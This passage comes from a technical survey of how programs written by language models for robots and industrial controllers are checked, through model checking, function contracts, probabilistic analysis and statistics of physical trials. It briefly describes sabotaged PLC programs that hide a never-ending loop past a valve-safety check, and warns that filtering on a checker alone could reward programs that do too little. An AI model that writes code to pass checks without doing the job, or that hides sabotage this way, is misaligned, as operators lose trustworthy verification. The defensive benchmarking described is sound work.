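Another test used two robots with different functions and rules. The indoor robot had the backpack task, and a Spot robot dog had to find a target and send a signal. The model wrote 20 programs per task. The probability of satisfying the rules rose by 30 percent on average, the figure given in the paper's abstract. With so few programs, each one shifts a task's pass rate by five percentage points, so this gain is much less certain than the first.

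Both tests measured whether the programs obeyed the rules, not whether they did their jobs. A program that does nothing also passes, so filtering by the checker alone could teach a model to write programs that do too little. The pass rates are now mainly of historical interest because they describe one old model, but the conversion and the search work the same way whichever model writes the program.

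### Source code with a limit on its loops

The automaton leaves out almost all data. Bounded model checking keeps the data and limits the length of the run instead. Consider a piece of C code that copies waypoints into an array called `route` with room for eight, numbered 0 to 7:

```
i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    route[i] = next_waypoint();
    i = i + 1;
}
```

The checker replaces the loop with a fixed number of copies of its body. It gives each new value of a variable its own name (i₀ = 0, i₁ = i₀ + 1 and so on) and translates the result into one large logical formula. A solver then looks for inputs that make a check fail, such as the check that the code uses only array positions that exist. With five copies, the code writes to positions 0 to 4 and the solver finds no array error. With nine copies, it finds that if n is 9, the last pass writes to position 8, which does not exist.

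The result for five copies does not cover a sixth pass. To check whether the loop can run that long, the checker can add an *unwinding assertion* after the last copy, which states that the loop has ended by then. With five copies, the assertion fails if n can be greater than 5. If earlier code guarantees that n is at most 8, eight copies are enough, the assertion holds, and the result covers every possible run of the loop. *CBMC* (2023), which describes a widely used checker for C, notes that a run without this assertion may find bugs but does not necessarily prove the program correct.

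A robot's main loop usually has no fixed limit on its number of passes. `while not at_goal()` may run for a minute or an hour. If each pass takes a tenth of a second, 100 copies of the loop body cover only ten seconds of driving. The automaton method can cover a delivery of any length because its model has so few states, but it cannot detect an array overrun or a speed in the wrong units. Some Python checkers do work on variable values, but Yang and colleagues point out that they look for errors such as division by zero and do not check a plan against a temporal rule.

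A loop invariant can remove the limit. It is a condition that holds before the loop and that every pass preserves, so it holds after any number of passes. Barrier certificates rely on a similar argument. *Kani* (2026), a paper on a checker for Rust, describes how a developer can attach such conditions to loops and functions and obtain an unbounded result from one query. Someone still has to find a condition strong enough to prove the property being checked.

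### Contracts and stand-ins

Programs with many functions quickly produce formulas too large to solve. The usual remedy is to check functions one at a time, with a contract for each. A contract has a precondition, which callers must meet, and a postcondition, which must hold when the function returns. For example, the contract for `stopping_distance(v)` might require `v` to be between 0 and 2 metres per second and guarantee a result between 0 and 3 metres.

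The checker first assumes the contract's precondition and checks that the function's code always satisfies the postcondition. Then, when it checks a function that calls `stopping_distance`, it replaces the call with a stand-in that may return any number from 0 to 3. The real function returns only some of those numbers, so whatever holds for the caller with all of them also holds with the real function, as *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (2026) explains. The checker must also show that the caller never passes in a speed above 2. If the function's check covered only a limited number of loop passes, the combined result has that limit too.

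The all-to-all sensor model is the same kind of stand-in, with a postcondition that allows either true or false. With a stricter contract for the pedestrian detector, such as "returns true whenever a person is ahead", the developer could prove much more about the street, but would have to assume the contract holds because no solver can check the detector against it.

### Language models that propose contracts

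People rarely write contracts because writing them is slow and the code runs without them. In *Agentic Model Checking*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) use language models to propose contracts and a bounded model checker to test them. Their system, BMC-Agent, reads a function and the code that calls it, proposes a contract, and chooses the loop limits and checks to apply.

In one example, a function reads four bytes from a given memory address. The language model first proposes the precondition that the address must not be empty. The solver finds a counterexample in which the address is valid but fewer than four bytes follow it. No caller in the program creates that situation, so the model tightens the precondition to "four readable bytes", and the function passes. Every caller must then be shown to supply four bytes.

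Tightening a precondition can also hide a real bug, because any counterexample disappears once the contract forbids the inputs that cause it. BMC-Agent therefore accepts a stricter precondition only if a solver finds no observed caller that violates it. This protects only against errors that known callers can trigger, so a newly generated robot program, as a new caller, needs its own check against the stored contracts.

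Sun and colleagues tested the system on several kinds of software, mostly with the Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 models and CBMC:

| Test | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 27 tasks from an Amazon code library, 7 of them faulty | 18 of 20 safe tasks proved, all 7 faults found; identical to CBMC alone |
| 29 Linux driver tasks, all with a known reachable error | error reached in 18, against 10 for CBMC alone |
| 600 functions of VibeOS, a largely AI-written operating system | 43 reports, of which manual review confirmed 21 |
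| Linux drivers | 42 fixes proposed, 14 merged by 23 November 2026 |
| 11 other projects | 68 defects confirmed by manual review |

The merged Linux fixes are the most convincing of these results, because the kernel's maintainers judged them independently. The comparison on the driver tasks is also informative, because both sides used the same solver and differed only in how the work was organised. The full system found 11 confirmed defects in 47 VibeOS functions, but only 2 when a fixed configuration replaced the one the language models chose.

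None of this software controlled a robot, and how far the results apply to robots depends on the kinds of fault found. In VibeOS, BMC-Agent mostly found memory and arithmetic errors. It confirmed no violations of documented contracts or of the required order of operations, whereas FM-Agent, a rival system that relies on a language model's reasoning instead of a solver, found six. Many of the merged Linux fixes concern what a driver should do after a failed step, so BMC-Agent's method can find ordering faults. But a developer has to supply an ordering rule such as "do not drive after seeing a pedestrian", because no tool can infer it from memory accesses.

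Checking each VibeOS function cost an estimated 15 US cents and took about 85 seconds. At that rate, checking a robot library of 200 functions would cost $30 and take under five hours, even one function at a time. A robot's function library stays the same for months while a language model writes a new program for each task, so a developer could check the library once, keep its contracts, and check each new program against stand-ins for the library functions. Writing contracts used to be laborious, which favoured checking either very small programs or a coarse automaton.

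The hard part is now deciding whether the contracts are right, because passing a check against a wrong specification is little evidence that a program is safe. A language model that infers a contract from faulty code may record the fault as intended behaviour, so BMC-Agent also looks at how callers use each function. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call specification the bottleneck.

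### Language models that choose each action

Some systems ask a language model what to do at every step instead of having it write a program. There is then no code to convert, but a checker can still treat the language model as a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a tool for this. The tool describes the current state in a prompt, reads an action from the reply and looks up the possible next states and their probabilities in a model of the environment. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The result is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The probabilistic model checker Storm then computes the exact chance of ever reaching a bad state.

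In one test, an agent must cross a frozen lake of 4 × 4 cells, four of which are holes. The ice is slippery, so a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. With four small open models of roughly 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, the agent fell into the water with a probability of 0.96 to 0.98. With a network trained by reinforcement learning for this task, the probability was 0.18.

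Mistral 7B's agent could not reach the goal, even though its probability of exactly 0 looks like the best result. Its Markov chain contained only four states, and any route to the goal passes through at least seven cells. The four states and ten transitions fit an agent that keeps pushing against the top edge and slides along it forever. A second query, for the probability of reaching the goal, would have revealed this failure.

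These models are old and small, so the numbers are weak evidence about current ones, but the limits of the method are more lasting. The tool has to query the language model in every reachable state, and checking 17 states with the slowest model took more than four hours. Gross and colleagues also fixed the random seed, so that the same prompt always gave the same answer, and the policy had no memory of earlier steps. The result doesn't cover a robot that samples its replies at random or keeps a conversation history. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) includes the randomness by modelling text generation as a Markov chain, but it checks properties of the text, not of a robot's movements.

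### Putting a measured error rate into the model

Probabilities also offer a way to say something about a neural detector without opening it up. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, studied an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. The researchers replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network confuses one state with another, measured on 11,108 images. For the heading, the table is:

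| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

In the model, when the aircraft is heading straight, the detector reports a left heading 30.4% of the time. The aircraft then steers as if that reading were correct, which changes its true state for the next step. The checker follows all these possibilities and adds up the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The size of the table depends on the number of states, not the size of the network, so the same approach would work for a very large detector. A query over 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

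The accuracy of the answer depends on the accuracy of the table. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are representative and that conditions stay the same. The table contains a zero because none of the 2,101 images with a left heading produced an estimate of "right". The true rate could still be as high as about 0.14%, at 95% confidence, but the model gives the event a probability of zero.

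The assumption that errors at each step are independent can matter more. Suppose the delivery robot's detector misses a standing pedestrian in 5% of images, and the robot looks ten times. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If the misses all come from dark coats that the detector misses every time, the chance is 5%, so assuming independence makes a program that drives after one clear reading look eight times too dangerous. Now suppose the robot looks only twice and drives only if both readings are clear. Independent errors give a 0.05² chance of missing the pedestrian both times, or 0.25%, but with dark coats the chance is still 5%, so the same assumption makes this program look twenty times too safe.

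Small samples add further uncertainty. If the 5% comes from 5 misses in 100 images, a 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%, and the 40% for ten independent looks could be anywhere from 15% to 70%. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) builds such intervals into the model and has the checker assume the worst combination of values inside them. The resulting guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − α in the data, a run satisfies the rule with probability at least 1 − β.

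They also check whether the guarantee still holds in a new place. Using new data from there, they calculate for each state the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. They recommend summarising these probabilities by their median, because states with little data would otherwise dominate. This is risky for safety, because a median of 95% allows almost half the states to have lower probabilities, and those could be the states in which someone is standing in front of the robot.

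### What a pass certifies

A pass in the automaton check shows only that the repaired delivery program, in a run of any length, never issues a drive command one step after a reading of "pedestrian". This result holds only if the converter kept the order of the calls and the checker works correctly.

The three kinds of check leave different parts of the robot as symbols:

| Part of the robot | Automaton check | Bounded check of source code | Probabilistic check |
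|---|---|---|---|
| Order of calls | all orders, any length | all orders, up to the loop limit | all orders, weighted by probability |
| Numbers and arrays | mostly dropped | exact, within the loop limit | a few coarse categories |
| Pedestrian detector | any reading at any time | any value its contract allows | measured error rates |
| Learned motion controller | the word "drive" | a stand-in with a contract | probabilities of the next state |
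| Time | one step per call | loop passes | steps of assumed length |

The automaton check uses the same symbol for `drive()` at walking pace and at five times that speed. The learned motion controller that carries out the call could steer into a wall without affecting the result. The model includes a call that fails or never returns only if somebody adds it. For example, Weißmann and colleagues set the feedback from welding guns and other devices to "success", so their result for the nine robots does not cover a failed weld.

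A robot's plan can pass model checking and still be unworkable. In *As You Wish*, Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026) had one language model write a farm robot's mission and another write a temporal-logic formula for it, then used SPIN to check the mission against the formula. A farmer asked for a 300-foot row of seeds in a field of roughly 285 by 275 feet. The language models had the field's dimensions, but the check covered the order of actions, not where they took place. The results list a mission to plant 300 feet, apparently the same one, as succeeding in five out of five trials.

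## Studies where checks, tests and runs of one program disagree

A rolling mill thins a hot steel slab by squeezing it between rollers in a series of passes. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write Python programs to control a simulated mill. The mill is not a robot, but the programs work like a robot's. Before each pass, a program reads measurements such as the slab's thickness and temperature, then chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The researchers evaluated 174 of these programs using proofs by a solver, randomized tests on 207 inputs, and simulations of complete jobs. The three methods disagreed about the program with the highest score.

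### Three proofs and a stall

The Z3 solver proved three safety rules for all 174 programs: a program never thins the slab below its target, never removes more than the mill can take off in one pass, and never chooses a negative reduction. These proofs were fairly easy to get because each program receives a list of possible reductions, from 0 to 50 millimetres in steps of 0.1, with the currently permitted ones marked. Every permitted reduction obeys all three rules, so any program that picks one passes, and the proofs mostly confirm that the list is marked correctly.

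No rule covered the force and torque that a pass produces. In 81 simulated jobs, the best program exceeded a force or torque limit 13 times, compared with 4 times for the researchers' simple hand-written program.

Siboni and colleagues also simulated 42 jobs outside the conditions in which they had developed the programs, with thinner targets, thicker slabs and other changes. The best program failed to finish five of them. Its logic for choosing a reduction, slightly simplified, is:

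```
remaining = thickness - target
if 0 < remaining <= largest_permitted:
    return remaining
return thickness * (1 - exp(-strain))
```

The first `return` is a finishing pass, which takes the slab straight to its target. In one job, the program had to roll a slab from 100 millimetres down to 2, and the slab reached a thickness of 5.400015 millimetres. The program then got stuck:

1. It still had 3.400015 millimetres to remove.
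2. The largest permitted reduction was 3.4, because the list goes up in steps of 0.1.
3. Since 3.400015 is greater than 3.4, the program skipped the finishing pass. The difference is 15 nanometres.
4. With `strain` at 0.1, the last line gave 5.400015 × (1 − e^−0.1), or about 0.51, which rounds to 0.5.
5. The simulated mill ignores any reduction below 1 millimetre, so the slab stayed at 5.400015 and the program made the same choice on every remaining pass.

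Choosing 0.5 millimetres breaks none of the three safety rules, and none of the audit's eight other rules requires progress. Siboni and colleagues suggest a rule that would have caught the stall, requiring a pass to remove at least 1 millimetre whenever at least that much remains and the list permits a 1-millimetre pass. Unlike "the slab eventually reaches its target", this rule concerns a single decision, so a solver or a test can check it without following the whole job. It still doesn't guarantee that the job finishes on time, because removing 98 millimetres at 1 millimetre per pass would take 98 passes, and the simulation allows 25.

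Factory-control programs provide another example of a missing property. A programmable logic controller is a computer that runs industrial equipment by repeating a cycle, called a scan, in which it reads its sensors, runs its program once and sets its outputs. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3*, wanted to reuse two public collections that pair normal water-system programs with sabotaged versions. In every sabotaged version, the attacker had left the valve logic unchanged and added a loop that never ends under certain conditions. Checking that each scan finishes therefore separates the sabotaged programs from the normal ones. Checking only the obvious rule, that the valves never open in a dangerous combination, would have labelled every sabotaged program safe, because that rule holds for both versions.

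Running a program from start to finish and scoring whether it completes its task can reveal a missing property, as it did for the steel programs. This method is less reliable against sabotage, because the tests must happen to include the sensor reading that triggers the loop. Dantas and colleagues found the right property by reading the altered code.

### A solver that proved something false

Another of the steel-rolling rules requires that, when two slabs differ only in thickness, the thicker one gets at least as large a reduction. At first the solver "proved" this rule for 63 programs, including the best one. But with a target of 5 millimetres and a limit of 20 millimetres per pass, the best program removes 2.0 millimetres from a slab 7.00 millimetres thick and only 0.7 millimetres from one 7.05 millimetres thick.

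The fault was in the software that translates Python into formulas for the solver. It could not process the helper function that chose the reduction, and instead of stopping, it kept the variable's earlier value, 0. A reduction that is always 0 never shrinks as the slab gets thicker, so the rule held for the formula but not for the program.

The same example shows that the stall can also occur with targets that are not unusually thin. The proofs cover targets between 5 and 15 millimetres, so they would not have applied to the job with the 2-millimetre target. The 7.05-millimetre slab is within that range, but a 0.7-millimetre pass is also too small for the mill, so a slab that reached this state would get stuck too.

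After the researchers corrected the translator, the solver could no longer decide the rule for any of the 174 programs, so only the randomized tests checked it. They found violations in 13 programs but still missed the one in the best program, probably because that program's finishing pass runs only when the remaining thickness is a whole number of tenths of a millimetre. A randomly drawn thickness almost never meets this condition, so the tests would probably have run only the last line of the code, where the reduction does grow with thickness.

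The audit had other faults. For a rule about waiting times, the solver compared a fixed formula with itself, so it reported a proof for all 174 programs. With the comparison corrected, it proved the rule for 98. The randomized tests also raised false alarms. Their lists of permitted actions differed from the simulator's, so 22 sound programs appeared to break a rule. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes a related fault in checkers for factory-control programs. The checkers left out the contents of some program blocks, so the solver could not distinguish clean programs from sabotaged ones.

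Running a checker on programs with known faults can expose errors like these, and so can comparing its verdicts with those of a second, independently built checker. In their benchmark study, Dantas and colleagues ran two checkers that use unrelated methods, and the verdicts agreed on all 24 program variants in one group. Such agreement makes a fault in the checkers less likely, but two checkers given the same wrong rule will produce the same wrong answer.

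### Well-formed specifications with the wrong meaning

A specification can be grammatical and still not mean what its author intended. For example, the pedestrian rule without its G covers only the first step. Developers who want robots to take instructions in plain language often have a language model write the specification, so it matters how often such mistakes occur.

*Planetarium* (2024) tested whether the language model GPT-4o could translate English descriptions of simple planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks, into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. Li and colleagues report that 96.1% of its answers had valid syntax and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. For roughly 70% of the descriptions, a planner could therefore have produced a correct plan for the wrong task.

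That result is now mainly historical. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 on a different task, deciding whether a written plan reaches its goal. In one condition, the language model translated the plan into a formal model and the goal into a temporal-logic formula, and a model checker decided whether the plan succeeded. In the other, the language model judged the plan directly. The last column below counts an unusable translation as a wrong answer.

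| Language model | Method | Unusable translation | Correct among the rest | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | model checker | 34.6% | 52.1% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | direct judgement | – | 80.4% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | model checker | 6.9% | 95.9% | 89% |
| GPT-5 | direct judgement | – | 99.6% | 99.6% |

GPT-5 wrote far better formal models than GPT-4o, but using a formal model lowered accuracy for both. These percentages may also overstate the quality of the translations, because a wrong formal model can still produce the right verdict. Ramani and colleagues noticed several cases in which GPT-5's formal model passed the check without fully capturing the plan. Today's language models probably make fewer such mistakes. The formal route also gives engineers a model they can inspect and correct, which direct judgement does not.

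Formal specifications did better in a 2023 experiment that Li and colleagues describe. Lang2LTL translated navigation commands for a Spot robot dog into temporal logic and passed them to a planner. It interpreted all 52 commands correctly, and the planner refused the 12 that were impossible to carry out. Code as Policies, which writes the robot's program directly, behaved acceptably on 23 of the 52 and did not explicitly recognise the impossible ones, though it coped better with rephrased commands. Navigation is a favourable case for formal translation because the commands mostly consist of places and the order in which to visit or avoid them.

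In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) wrote the specifications by hand, which avoided translation errors. Their tool, Astrogator, checks programs in Ansible, a language for configuring computers. Six language models wrote 1,260 programs for 21 tasks, and the researchers determined which programs worked, mostly by running them on virtual machines.

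| | Astrogator accepted | Astrogator rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 334 correct programs | 277 (82.9%) | 57 (17.1%) |
| 926 incorrect programs | 70 (7.6%) | 856 (92.4%) |

Of the 70 incorrect programs that Astrogator accepted, 49 came from one task, copying a file from one place to another on a remote machine. These programs copied a file from a different computer instead. Astrogator accepted them because it could not rule out that the new file had the right contents. It also rejected some correct programs over harmless differences in notation, such as `LC_ALL="C"` where it expected the setting `LC_ALL=C`.

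About 80% of the accepted programs were correct, but this figure depends heavily on the share of all the programs that were correct, which was only 26.5%. Suppose a better language model wrote 1,000 programs, 900 of them correct, and Astrogator's error rates stayed the same. Astrogator would accept 746 correct programs and only 8 incorrect ones. It would also reject 154 correct programs and 92 incorrect ones, so most of its rejections would be false alarms. Developers who get used to false alarms may start to ignore correct rejections too.

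People write wrong specifications too. In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had engineers audit a published benchmark of 117 factory-control tasks, who found defects in the pass criteria of 43. After further review, the researchers corrected wrong constants, contradictions and rules that any program would satisfy.

Catching a wrong specification requires comparing it with evidence that does not come from the same reading of the instruction. A person can look at particular runs and judge whether they match what the instruction meant. Astrogator makes this easier by listing the assumptions under which a program meets the specification, such as that a certain user account exists.

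### Controllers that pass on paper

Tu and colleagues also compared four methods for writing controller programs with language models. They gave each method 65 tasks, using seven language models, and scored the programs in two ways. A static check searched the program's text for expected features, such as a required function call or constant. A live test ran the program and a hidden reference program on controller software with the same inputs, and the score was the share of outputs that matched.

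| Method | Programs that built | Static score | Live score | Live score with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | 58.7% | 75.7 | 22.4 | 54.5 |
| AutoPLC | 81.5% | 74.0 | 31.4 | 61.1 |
| Agents4PLC | 71.2% | 71.7 | 30.3 | 63.6 |
| SemaPLC | 89.4% | 81.6 | 52.2 | 65.4 |

The three older methods are within four points of each other on the static check. LLM4PLC has the best static score of the three and the worst live score. Part of the gap between static and live scores arises because a program that doesn't build gets zero in the live test but can still earn static points for its text. But with GPT-5.5, at least 98.5% of the programs built under every method, and live scores still reached only 54.5 to 65.4, compared with static scores of 84 to 89. SemaPLC, which Tu and colleagues developed, had the lowest static score with GPT-5.5 and the highest live score. The live test is also imperfect.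 It requires exact matches, so it can penalise a correct program that behaves slightly differently from the reference.

In one refinery task, a live test caught an error in a draft program that had compiled without errors. The program had to output 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when a sensor failed, with the sensor failure taking priority. The draft used 2,500 for both cases, so it gave the wrong output when the test simulated a low flow. SemaPLC then had the language model repair the program.

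Tu and colleagues also tried a formal checker, which reached a verdict on 75.7% of the properties of programs without timers or decimal numbers, but on none of the properties of the 32 programs that used timers. The published pass rates count these undecided properties as failures, so a low rate can reflect the limits of the checker as well as faults in the programs.

Running a program on a live controller can miss faults if the controller isn't connected to any machinery. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) connected generated programs to simulated equipment. In one of their examples, a program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and then raises a lift. If the gripper takes longer than that to close, the lift goes up without the workpiece. A check of the order of the commands alone would pass this program, because the order is right and the mistake is an assumption about how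 fast the equipment responds.

GPT-5.5 completed 84.0% of the easy cases but only 24.5% of the hard ones, in which separate jobs share equipment. Kim and colleagues also found that the task failed or the equipment broke a safety rule in 37.3% of the cases run with programs that had passed a basic check of their format and their connections to sensors and motors.

Methods that include verification steps did no better overall than GPT-5.5 on its own. In a matched comparison, GPT-5.5 alone had a failure-or-violation rate of 39.2%, while the four methods in the table above, also running on GPT-5.5, had rates of 40.7% to 48.8%. SemaPLC did better than GPT-5.5 alone on medium-difficulty tasks that involved moving workpieces (94.8% against 85.4%) but much worse on the hard ones (9.8% against 28.7%). Kim and colleagues had to adapt the methods and limit their computing budgets, so the original versions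 might have performed better. But a method that ranks first on a live controller can rank lower when its programs have to move simulated machinery.

One of the failures occurred because the program and its specification contained the same mistake. Agents4PLC generates both the program and the properties to check. In one task, both required the machine to hold a workpiece until the receiving device confirmed that it had it, but the receiver could not confirm until the machine let go. The program passed its checks and then waited forever. Simulated equipment exposed the mistake because its behaviour did not depend on how Agents4PLC had interpreted the sensor signal. The simulation could also be wrong, as Kim and colleagues have not compared it with measurements from real machines.

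### Which errors stay fixed

Defenders of formal methods can reply that people find errors like these and fix them once. The steel-rolling audit supports them. It takes about a twentieth of a second per program, so after a repair to the checker or the addition of a progress rule, the researchers could recheck all 174 programs in about ten seconds. Repeating a series of physical trials could take weeks. How far a single fix reaches depends on what was wrong:

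| What was wrong | Evidence that exposes it | What one fix covers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | runs judged by a person, or by a simulation built independently of the program | that specification |
| Missing property | complete jobs under unusual conditions | every program that must obey the same set of rules |
| Checker | programs with known faults, or a second checker | every program, after a recheck |
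| Environment model | measurements and runs on the real equipment | every program, until the equipment or surroundings change |

The reply is strongest for checkers, since many programs share one checker and developers can test it like any other software. Kim and colleagues tested the rules they used to judge simulated runs by writing 542 deliberately faulty programs. Each program triggered the rule it was meant to break.

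An error can survive for years even in work that experts have examined closely. *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* (2021) gives an example from distributed systems, in which several computers must agree on a result by exchanging messages. EPaxos, a well-known method for reaching such agreement, was published with a formal specification and a safety proof written by hand, but a safety bug was found several years later. The paper gives this as a reason for more formal verification, and adds that working out a full formal proof often helps people better understand why a design is correct. It also says that verifying one large protocol may take several months.

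Months of work can be worthwhile for a protocol that will run on thousands of computers, but for robots, that much effort is worthwhile only for parts that many programs share, such as the checker and permanent safety rules.

Fixing an error once is less likely to be enough when the error is in the specification or the environment model. If a language model writes a new specification for every instruction, each one can contain a different error, so correcting one doesn't correct the next. An environment model can also become wrong without anyone changing it. If a gripper slows down with wear, a waiting time that was long enough when an engineer measured it may later be too short.

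## Success rates from physical trials

A physical trial uses the robot's real cameras, motors and brakes, so nobody has to describe them in equations. The results reflect effects such as gripper wear even if nobody has modelled them. But a developer can carry out only a limited number of trials, and must infer from them how the robot will perform in all its runs in service.

### The range of rates behind a score

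Suppose the delivery robot completes all 20 of its test deliveries. Its estimated success rate is 100%, but a robot that succeeds only 90% of the time would also complete all 20 in about 12% of such tests, because 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. Over many studies, a 95% method produces intervals that contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

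The exact method, called Clopper–Pearson, sets the lower limit at the true success rate that would give a 2.5% chance of a score at least as good as the one observed. For 20 successes in 20 trials, that means solving p²⁰ = 0.025, which gives p = 0.025^(1/20) = 0.832. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the same lower limit of 83.2%. For imperfect scores, the method adds up the probabilities of every score at least as good as the one observed. It finds the upper limit in the same way, using the scores no better than the one observed and the remaining 2.5%.

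Robotics papers more often use the Wilson interval, which has a simple formula. It contains every p for which the observed rate s/n lies within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for p gives

(s + z²/2 ± z√(s(n − s)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

When every run succeeds, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²). For 10 successes in 10 runs, it is 10/13.84, or 72%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists this figure for its ten-run tests.

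| Successes | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 69.2–100% | 72.2–100% |
| 18 of 20 | 68.3–98.8% | 69.9–97.2% |
| 20 of 20 | 83.2–100% | 83.9–100% |

The Wilson interval is narrower because it relies on an approximation that is least accurate for rates near 0 or 100%. A robot with a true success rate of 72% gets ten out of ten 3.7% of the time, more than the intended 2.5%. Safety claims usually concern rates close to 100%, so the exact method suits them better.

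### Trials without a failure

For a safety rule, the usual result is a run of trials with no violation at all. If each trial fails with probability r, independently of the others, then all n trials pass with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the highest failure rate that the clean record leaves open:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no failures in 20 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 13.9%, and with none in 50 it is 5.8%. The bound for 20 trials corresponds to a success rate of at least 86.1%. This is slightly higher than the 83.2% above because the whole 5% error allowance applies to the upper limit on the failure rate, instead of being split between an upper and a lower limit. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n.

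Someone planning trials can also use (1 − r)^N to calculate how likely N trials are to miss an event that happens with probability r. The last column of the table below shows this probability for the faulty delivery program, which drives at a second pedestrian on one delivery in a thousand.

| Trials, none failed | Failure rate still possible (95% confidence) | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 event |
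|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 98% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |

Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and hourly failure targets in safety standards can require far more. The bound is looser when violations are counted per pedestrian encounter. If the delivery robot meets a pedestrian on every fifth test delivery, 50 deliveries without a violation include about 10 encounters, and the violation rate per encounter could still be as high as 26%.

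If one trial fails, the exact method needs about 4,740 trials to support the same claim. A team that planned 2,995 clean runs might see one failure and decide to continue to 4,740. Either plan on its own has a 5% chance of approving a robot whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000. If the team starts with the first plan and switches to the second after one failure, the chance rises to 7.6%, because the robot has a second opportunity to pass.

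### Deciding which of two controllers is better

Developers often want to know whether a new learned controller, or "policy" in most robotics papers, beats the old one. The number of trials each controller needs is approximately

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference that does not exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For success rates of 60% and 70%, n is 356, the number that Gao and colleagues also report. Because the gap is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many trials.

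Testing both controllers from the same starting positions can reduce the number of runs needed to compare them. When both succeed or both fail, the pair of runs gives no information about which is better, so the number of pairs needed depends on how often their results differ. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) gives the example of two controllers with success rates of 50% and 70%. Separate tests need 93 runs per controller, or 186 in total. If the results differ at 30% of starting positions, 57 pairs are enough, or 114 runs. For success rates of 60% and 70%, with results still differing at 30% of positions, the same formula gives 234 pairs.

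A sequential test lets testers stop once the answer looks clear without producing too many false alarms, because it sets a stricter threshold from the start. Checking an ordinary test after every run and stopping at the first favourable result does produce too many, for the same reason that the team above had a 7.6% error rate.

A betting game shows why this works. A tester starts with £1. Each time exactly one controller succeeds, the tester bets half the money, at even odds, that it was the new one. If the controllers are equally good, every bet is fair, and the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 through fair bets is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check the results after every trial, declare the new controller better when the money reaches £20, and still be wrong at most 5% of the time. Eight wins in a row are enough, since each win multiplies the money by 1.5 and 1.5⁸ is about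 26.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a more efficient test for comparing two robot controllers. The tester fixes the false-alarm rate and the maximum number of trials in advance. After each pair of runs, the test either continues or stops with a verdict. The number of trials saved depends on how much the controllers differ. For one small difference, even an ideal test would have needed about 500 trials per controller. Gao and colleagues put the saving from a sequential test at up to 32%. *AnyRank* (2026) extends the approach to ranking several controllers, where each additional comparison creates another chance of a false alarm.

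Scoring partial progress saves more trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reanalysed robot trials using scores for how much of the task the robot completed. According to Abuelsamen's summary, this cut physical trials by about 45%, and a difference that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish took 18 with a continuous score. To get the same saving for a safety rule, a developer would need a graded measure, such as the smallest distance between the delivery robot and a pedestrian.

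### Toyota's 1,800 blind trials

Toyota Research Institute ran one of the largest carefully controlled studies of learned controllers to test whether a robot learns a task better if its network has first trained on many other tasks. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the institute's LBM team (2025) trained one network on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering more than 500 tasks. The team then fine-tuned copies of it on single tasks and compared them with networks of the same design that had trained only on that task.

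The physical robots had two arms mounted at a table. Three of the eight tasks were short, such as turning a mug the right way up, and had appeared in the training data. The other five were new and longer. In one, the robot had to core an apple, cut it into slices, wipe the knife and put it away.

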